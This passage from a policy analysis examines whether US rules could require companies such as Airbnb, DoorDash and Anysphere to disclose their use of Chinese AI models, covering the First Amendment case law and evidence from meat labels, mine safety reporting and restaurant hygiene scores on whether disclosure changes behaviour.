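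- ***Central Hudson*** (1980) applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.
- ***Zauderer*** (1985) is the lenient test. It covers commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". They must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass.

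The lenient test comes from a case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this, because the First Amendment gave him little protection for withholding a plain fact about his own services.

The choice of test often decides the case. The dissent in the D.C. Circuit's *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* quotes the meat industry's lawyer, who told the judges that the industry should win under *Central Hudson*. The lawyer said it would lose only if *Zauderer* covered any government interest, however speculative.

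### Meat labels and conflict minerals

Public Citizen's *American Meat Institute v. Department of Agriculture* describes an Agriculture Department rule that made retailers name each country where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The meat industry challenged the rule and lost in July 2014, when the full federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit, 2014) held that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures required for reasons other than preventing deception. The court found the government's interest substantial because of the long history of origin labels, consumers' demonstrated wish for them on food, and the need to trace outbreaks of disease.

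Tushnet (2014), in *COOL story, part 1*, noted that the judges were deeply divided over compelled disclosures. Lammi (2014), of the Washington Legal Foundation, objected that the court had let the department repeatedly change its stated reason for the labeling rule.

Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote a concurrence in the D.C. Circuit's *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2014) that is especially relevant to Chinese AI. He agreed that the government could require country-of-origin labels on meat, but thought the real purpose was to support American farmers. He suggested that the government had avoided saying so for fear of international repercussions. He considered the purpose acceptable because the United States had required origin marks on many imports since 1890. The Trump administration is in a similar position, since it wants to discourage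 Chinese models without angering Beijing.

The second case had the opposite outcome. The National Association of Manufacturers challenged a 2012 SEC rule covering listed companies whose products needed tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. If a company could not show that its minerals had not financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of Congo, it had to state in a report to the SEC and on its own website that its products had not been "found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

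A panel of the D.C. Circuit struck down that description in April 2014, partly because it thought *Zauderer* applied only to disclosures meant to prevent deception. The meat ruling overturned this reasoning three months later, so the panel reconsidered the case. In August 2015 it reached the same result by two votes to one, for new reasons. It held that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and labels at the point of sale, not a company's report about its supply chain. It added that the government had only speculated that the description would reduce the fighting, and that the description was controversial because it made a company tell consumers that its products were ethically tainted.

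The court struck down the description but left most of the rule in place. Companies still had to investigate their minerals, file a report and post it on their websites. This supports the case for requiring a plain notice about Qwen, because the judges objected most to the accusation companies had to make.

The two cases are hard to reconcile completely. A retailer's label and a company's website can both tell a buyer where something came from, and Judge Sri Srinivasan argued in dissent that the lenient test should have covered the minerals rule too. A plain origin notice on a company's website falls between the two cases because it gives the same kind of information as the meat label but appears where the minerals report did.

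### The law since 2018

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion tell patients about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The justices refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned services that the state provided and because abortion is a controversial topic. They did not question the legality of purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

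Later courts have disagreed about how controversial a required disclosure can be. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed a city to make shops warn customers about phone radiation. The judges thought this did not force the shops to take sides in a heated political dispute. But courts have struck down cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risks. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

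Sokhansanj and Arnold see a rough pattern in these decisions. Judges seem more suspicious when a company has to suggest that its own product is harmful than when it only has to explain how the product works. This pattern also fits the results in the meat and minerals cases, though it isn't a formal rule.

The closest AI case is a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI to stop California's training-data law. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) notes that xAI brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, and that in April it also sued over Colorado's AI law. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which owns Anysphere, so the disclosure plan would affect a group that has already challenged state AI laws in court.

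On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the California law while the case continued, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, because they help people compare AI models. But he doubted that the lenient test applied so far beyond misleading advertising, and used *Central Hudson* instead. He also said xAI might still win the case.

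xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues there for a relaxed test, on the ground that transparency laws help people make informed decisions. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups also backs California, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Its decision would matter a great deal for the disclosure plan, because Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere all have their headquarters in San Francisco and could probably sue there.

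### Two sample notices

Suppose a rule required Airbnb to show one of these notices. Both are invented.

- **Neutral:** "This assistant uses a modified version of Qwen, a model first developed by Alibaba, a company based in China."
- **Warning:** "Warning: this company uses Chinese AI, which may censor answers, expose your data and make America dependent on a foreign adversary."

| Question | Neutral notice | Warning |
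|---|---|---|
| Is it purely factual? | Yes, if the model really descends from Qwen | No; the claim about data is misleading when a US host runs the model, and the claim about dependence is a prediction |
| Is it uncontroversial? | Probably, though a company would point to the dispute over Chinese AI | No |
| Does it concern the company's own service? | Yes | Only partly; the last claim concerns national policy |
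| Likely result under *Zauderer* | Probably lawful | Probably outside the test |
| Likely result under *Central Hudson* | Uncertain | Probably unlawful |

The neutral notice's legality is uncertain under *Central Hudson* because the government would have to show that the notice directly serves a substantial interest. Protecting guests' data is a weak justification, since Airbnb's US providers already prevent Alibaba from receiving the data. Warning guests about slanted answers is a stronger one, at least for guests who ask about Taiwan. Reducing dependence on China is probably a substantial interest, but the government would need evidence that notices reduce that dependence.

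Airbnb would also point to gaps in the rule. The company would not have to disclose its use of an American model with the same flaws. If the rule covered only companies, a federal website could use Alibaba's model without telling anyone. Such gaps suggest that the rule does not really serve the interest the government claims.

Where the notice appears also affects whether the lenient test applies. A notice beside the chat window resembles a product label, while one on a page about corporate policies resembles the minerals report, which the D.C. Circuit placed outside that test.

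A requirement to disclose internal uses would be harder to defend. DoorDash's customers never deal with the system that routes some of its internal tasks through Kimi, so a notice about it would tell them little about what they are buying. A court might decide that the notice was not commercial speech and apply strict scrutiny. This is another reason to limit a rule to models that answer customers or handle their records.

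Even a neutral notice could be challenged over its wording. Anysphere could reasonably object to calling Composer 2 "a Chinese model" when three quarters of the computing used to build it came after the Kimi base. Defining the term in the rule might not help, because the panel in the minerals case refused to let the government make a loaded phrase factual by defining it. Anysphere would have much less reason to dispute a statement that it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

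### Would the aim of shaming companies matter?

An origin label nearly always discourages some people from buying foreign goods. The D.C. Circuit knew this when it upheld the meat labels, so the wish to discourage the use of Chinese models would not by itself invalidate a neutral notice. That wish would be a bigger legal problem for the warning, because the text reveals it. In the minerals case, Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that making a company publicly condemn itself may well change behaviour more than the government's own criticism would, and he thought this made the requirement worse under the Constitution.

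Reuters' three unnamed sources would probably carry little weight in court. In the California case, xAI argued that the law's true aim was to change models' output, citing remarks about bias that appeared in an official analysis of the bill. Judge Bernal was not persuaded, because the remarks came from a supporter's testimony and the law contained nothing like them.

Public statements by the officials who issue a rule are more dangerous to it in court. In late August 2026 a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in a dispute with the Department of War, whose leaders had attacked the company on social media. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, argues that the case shows how officials hurt themselves with flimsy security claims and hostile posts. If Bessent announced that the notices would embarrass companies into dropping Qwen, Airbnb's lawyers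 would quote him in a challenge to the rule.

Hiding the aim is also risky. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the first Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason it gave was contrived. An agency that claimed only to want to inform consumers could face the same objection if its internal emails discussed shaming companies. The safest course would be to state openly that the notice lets customers who prefer American technology choose it, which is close to the purpose Kavanaugh accepted in the meat case.

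An order Trump issued in December 2025 also makes the administration's position more awkward. It told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. The order does not prevent a federal disclosure rule, but companies challenging one would cite it in court.

### A government list instead

The government could avoid most of the free-speech problem by publishing the information itself. In its first ruling on conflict minerals, the D.C. Circuit suggested that the government could compile its own list of products from information that companies submitted. A court that applied *Central Hudson* to the disclosure plan would probably ask why officials had not tried this.

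Officials also have clearer authority to collect such information than to order public notices. IEEPA expressly allows compulsory reports about foreign property, and requiring a report would less clearly "regulate or prohibit" the import of weights. The FTC can separately order companies to answer detailed questions about their business, even without suspecting them of wrongdoing. The main difficulty would be publishing the information, because federal law protects trade secrets and confidential business information. Anysphere, which had tried to stop outsiders from reading Cursor's traffic, might well have claimed that protection for the name of its base model.

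Officials need no new power to publish what is already public about a company's use of Chinese models. The House chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere in their November report and described how each uses these models. The Treasury could repeat those facts on its website, as long as it did not threaten to punish the companies for lawful choices.

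## Would disclosure change what companies do?

Airbnb could post a notice on its website and keep using Qwen. It would have a reason to switch only if it expected to lose more from the reaction to the notice than it saves by using the model. Enough people would have to read the notice, object to the use of Qwen, and act on that objection. Airbnb would also need another model that does the job.

Airbnb's experience is a partial test of the effect of disclosure. Its chief executive praised Qwen publicly in October 2025, and the House committees began investigating in April 2026. After a year of publicity, some of it hostile, Airbnb was still using Qwen for customer service when Reuters published *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* in November. But the company's statement stressed how few Chinese models it uses, so it apparently felt some pressure. Companies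 whose use is still secret may be more sensitive to publicity.

### Who would read it?

Few customers read a company's policy pages. A notice beside the chat window would reach more of them, but many Airbnb guests contact support only after they have booked, when it is too late to choose another company. They also picked Airbnb mainly for the house and the price.

Journalists, competitors and politicians are more likely than customers to read the disclosures, so the plan probably depends more on them. Within days, a reporter could search hundreds of websites and publish a list of companies that use Chinese models. A rival could advertise that it uses only American AI.

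Business buyers have security staff who check suppliers, and they can refuse to sign a contract. But they may care more about where a model runs than about who made it. In Artificial Analysis' *AI Adoption Survey* (2025), 55 percent of the 574 people who answered the question said they would use Chinese models if they were hosted outside China. In *US and European users open to Chinese AI models like DeepSeek*, Jiang (2025) reports that 71 percent of the American respondents were willing to use Chinese models, though more than half would do so only on non-Chinese infrastructure. The sample leaned heavily towards engineers and AI companies, so it probably overstates how willing an ordinary purchasing department would be to use these models. Still, a notice that left out the American host would omit what these buyers cared about most.

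### Would they care?

The best experiment on this is Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*. In April 2026, they had 403 American adults debate either government surveillance or social media with a chatbot. They told some participants that an American company had made it and others that a Chinese company had. All participants talked to the same OpenAI model, which argued against their opinions.

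Before the debate, participants trusted the supposedly Chinese chatbot's honesty and intentions a little less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but thought it just as competent. After three rounds, their views had moved towards the chatbot's position by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the label made no detectable difference. The researchers conclude that origin labels alone may offer weak protection against foreign influence.

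This weakens one of the better arguments for a notice, that it would make people more careful with a Chinese model's answers. The participants paid more attention to the label than most website visitors would, because the researchers excluded anyone who couldn't remember it. But the study did not test whether customers would leave. Participants had no other chatbot to choose and no personal data at stake, and neither topic was about China.

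Opinion polls also find distrust of Chinese AI, but they don't show what people would do about it. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which respondents rated China higher on capability than on trust. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. A company with mostly Republican customers might therefore worry more about a notice, but customers who want the United States to lead would not necessarily cancel a holiday booking because the company uses a Chinese model.

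Some technologists are not ashamed of using Chinese models. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Firefox maker Mozilla, is open about having switched to Kimi (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models come from*).

### Meat labels changed costs more than shopping

The closest precedent for an origin notice is the meat label that the courts upheld. In *Revealed Demand for Country-of-Origin Labeling of Meat in the United States* (2013), Taylor and Tonsor compared grocery sales in the two years before and after the rule took effect in March 2009. Their model allowed for prices, total spending and the season, and they included turkey, which was exempt, to see whether shoppers moved towards labelled meat. They found no change in demand for beef, pork or chicken. According to K-State Research and Extension's *Study* (2019), Tonsor later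 extended the analysis to 2015, when the labelling rule ended, and again found that it had probably not affected demand.

Earlier surveys had predicted that shoppers would pay more for American meat. Many of those surveys used hypothetical questions, so any poll in which people promise to avoid Chinese AI may also be unreliable.

The sales data, however, showed how much beef people bought but not which country it came from. If shoppers had swapped Canadian steaks for American ones, total beef sales would have looked the same. The study is therefore good evidence that labels did not make people buy more labelled meat, but much weaker evidence about whether labels moved them from foreign to domestic products, which is the shift officials want for AI.

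The labels did affect foreign suppliers in another way, by giving meat companies a reason to prefer American cattle even if no shopper read a label. Taylor and Tonsor cite an industry estimate that the rule cost $1.50 for each animal of purely American origin, but $45.50 to $59 for each animal of mixed origin, because companies had to track the mixed cattle separately. They also cite a study estimating that the rule widened the price gap between Canadian and American cattle by $6.04 per hundredweight.

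An AI rule could work the same way. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to record each model's source, version, licence, file hashes, hosting location and owner, both in testing and in live products. If the law required such records only for Chinese models, some legal departments would forbid using those models. This may be the most likely way for the plan to succeed, and it would work even if customers never read the disclosures.

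### Where disclosure has worked

The most encouraging evidence comes from mining. A 2010 law required mine owners that file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in those reports. The records were already on a government website, so any effect had to come from making them more prominent. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC.

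Safety citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent relative to the other mines, while productivity fell by 0.9 percent, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. When a company reported a citation in an SEC filing as well as on the government site, the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much after the most serious safety orders.

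Supporters of the disclosure plan can fairly use this result to answer the objection that Airbnb's use of Qwen is already public. But the mining law put the facts into documents that professional investors read, while a page on a company's website is more like the government site those investors had ignored. Investors also had good reason to dislike dangerous mines, which can lead to closures and lawsuits, but they may be pleased to learn that Airbnb uses a cheap model.

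Restaurant hygiene scores also show that the placement of a disclosure matters. When San Francisco's scores appeared on the review site Yelp, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. An alert on the worst restaurants' pages cut intentions to buy by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another. People saw the scores while choosing where to eat, and a restaurant could improve its score by cleaning its kitchen.

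A more famous result about restaurants is doubtful. Los Angeles introduced hygiene grades in 1998, and a 2003 study credited them with a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the result did not hold with better data and methods, partly because California's largest salmonella outbreak had distorted the comparison. Jin and Leslie, who wrote the original study, maintained in a 2019 reply that admissions had fallen relative to central and northern California, but acknowledged that the decline was insignificant relative to the rest of southern California.

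The conflict-minerals rule shows why disclosure should not be judged by the paperwork it produces. The SEC expected initial compliance to cost companies $3 billion to $4 billion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, credits the rule with encouraging companies to trace their minerals. But GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) found no empirical evidence that the rule had reduced violence in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Armed groups kept fighting over gold, which is harder to trace and easier to smuggle than the other minerals. *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Haven't Brought Peace to the DRC* (2024), published on the lawyers' website TheCorporateCounsel.net, reports that the rule even contributed to the spread of violence at some mines.

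The mining and Yelp disclosures reached people who were about to make a decision, and the companies could fix the problem. A notice that a company uses Chinese AI would do less well on both counts unless buyers saw it before the purchase and the company could switch to a good American model. The notice also would not include a grade, so it would not reward a company for moving to a safer Chinese model.

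### A break-even example

Suppose a travel company serves 10 million customers a year and earns $30 from each after costs. Its support assistant runs on Kimi K2.7 Code, with the volumes and uncached prices from the earlier price comparison. Switching to another model would cost $300,000, which the company spreads over three years. All these figures except the model prices are assumptions.

The company should switch if the notice would otherwise cost it more customers than this:

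customers lost = (extra model cost per year + yearly share of switching cost) ÷ profit per customer

| | Switch to Claude Opus 5.5 | Switch to Amazon's Ergo |
|---|---|---|
| Extra model cost per year | $490,000 | $29,000 |
| Yearly share of switching cost | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost of switching per year | $590,000 | $129,000 |
| Lost customers that would justify it | About 19,700 (0.2%) | About 4,300 (0.04%) |

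If the notice is on a policy page, perhaps 1 percent of customers read it, 10 percent of those readers object, and 20 percent of the objectors leave. The company loses 2,000 customers and $60,000 a year, so it keeps Kimi. If the notice is more prominent and 5 percent read it, the company loses 10,000 customers and $300,000 a year, so it switches to Ergo, though it would still rather accept the loss than pay for Opus.

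A company choosing its first model has no switching cost, so it would pick Ergo over Kimi if it expected the notice to drive away more than about 960 customers. Even the notice on the policy page would drive away more than that. The plan may therefore deter new users of Chinese models more than existing ones, whom officials want to shame.

Disclosure could cost more for a company that sells to other businesses. If a bank pays a software supplier $1 million a year and refuses to accept Chinese models, losing the bank would cost the supplier more than either switch. Anysphere and Thomson Reuters therefore have more reason to fear a notice than Airbnb does.

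Most users already have a substitute. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 5.8 percent of businesses that spend money on AI used model-serving platforms in June, which is Ramp's best proxy for use of open-source and Chinese models. Of those businesses, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. But they evidently chose not to use those companies' models for everything, probably because of price.

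For heavy users, the savings can be much larger than any plausible loss of revenue from customers leaving. Park (2026) gives a price of $0.14 per million input tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $5.00 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At those prices, a startup whose agents read 100 billion tokens a month would pay $14,000 a month for DeepSeek or $500,000 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since released much cheaper models, so the gap is now smaller, but such a startup would probably still post the notice and keep DeepSeek.

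### Side effects

Some companies would try to keep using a Chinese model without disclosing it. They could buy a product built on a renamed derivative. Cursor's customers were already using one before Anysphere disclosed that it was based on Kimi. Companies could also move a Chinese model from a cloud catalogue to rented machines, where it is harder to detect. Officials would then know less than before, and only the companies that disclosed honestly would be embarrassed.

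Notices could also make Chinese models look normal. Shaming works best when few companies are named. If Airbnb, DoorDash and Thomson Reuters all posted notices, a cautious manager might conclude that models from Alibaba and other Chinese developers were good enough for serious companies.

Small companies would find the record-keeping hardest, because they have no compliance department and often depend most on cheap models. Li (2026) makes a similar complaint about American restrictions in general in *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up the bill*, published in Beijing Review. The magazine is owned by the Chinese state and has an obvious interest in the argument, but the cost is real. Even if the rule exempted small firms, their larger customers might still demand the records.

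China might retaliate, although a notice would give it less reason to than sanctions would. Canada and Mexico challenged the meat labels at the World Trade Organization and won the right to impose retaliatory tariffs, and Congress repealed the labels for beef and pork in 2015. China could respond to an AI notice by making its own companies disclose their use of American software. It could also restrict new open-weight releases, but that would drive American companies away from Chinese models faster than a notice would.

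### The case for trying it anyway

In their foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee point out that Americans deal with AI every day without knowing it, for example when a pharmacy texts them about a prescription. People cannot avoid a Chinese model if nobody tells them it is there. Supporters can therefore see a notice as worthwhile even if only a few people act on it, and a sentence on a website costs little once a company has the records.

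Supporters can also argue that the market will not correct the problem on its own because, as Mark Montgomery told Smalley, companies will keep putting low initial costs ahead of security. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission says that wide adoption leads developers to improve Chinese models, which attracts more users. Even a small deterrent could slow that cycle a little, though developers worldwide contribute to it and the rule would cover only American companies.

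Critics can reply that the notice puts pressure on the wrong companies, because it treats a business that runs Qwen through an American host much like one that sends its customers' messages to China. Customers might also judge how dangerous a model is by the country it comes from.

### Telling the government instead

If companies reported their use of Chinese models to the government in confidence, they would have less reason to hide it, and officials would know whom to warn about a dangerous flaw. Officials could also count how many companies use at least one Chinese model.

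US policymakers are already considering proposals for other kinds of AI reporting. One, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require companies to tell the government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models*).

Confidential reports would not embarrass anyone, so they would do little to discourage adoption beyond the cost of preparing them. The public notice is the better tool if officials mainly want to discourage adoption, but it is a poor way to find out where the models are used, because it gives companies a reason not to check.

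### The safe-harbour proposal

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed giving companies better American models to choose from. Leading AI developers want Congress to give them a safe harbour from antitrust liability when they cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. The institute proposes limiting this protection to developers that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

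The proposal addresses the disclosure plan's biggest weakness for many companies, which is that they have no reliable American substitute. A schedule would let a company plan its next upgrade, and competition between hosts would keep the new models cheap, as it has with Chinese ones. Nobody would have to define what counts as a Chinese model or search for hidden derivatives.

Offering developers antitrust protection in exchange for open releases has its own problems. Developers could decline if they thought the releases would cost them more than the protection was worth. They could also release models just capable enough to qualify, so the outcome would depend heavily on who defines "capable". Chinese developers could download the American weights and build on them. And the strongest models are the most likely to fail a risk evaluation because of their hacking abilities, so a strict evaluator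 might approve only models too weak to replace Kimi.

The antitrust protection might also make it easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to coordinate on prices or customers, because it lets them share information about attacks. Cheap open-weight models exist partly to keep such companies in check. Congress could limit the protection to security work and end it for any developer that missed a release.

The House chairmen's proposals for federal computing and purchases have a similar aim but require public money. Either approach would take longer than ordering companies to post a notice, but would also make a notice more effective, because the travel company in the example would switch from Kimi to Ergo after losing far fewer customers than it would have to lose before paying for Opus.
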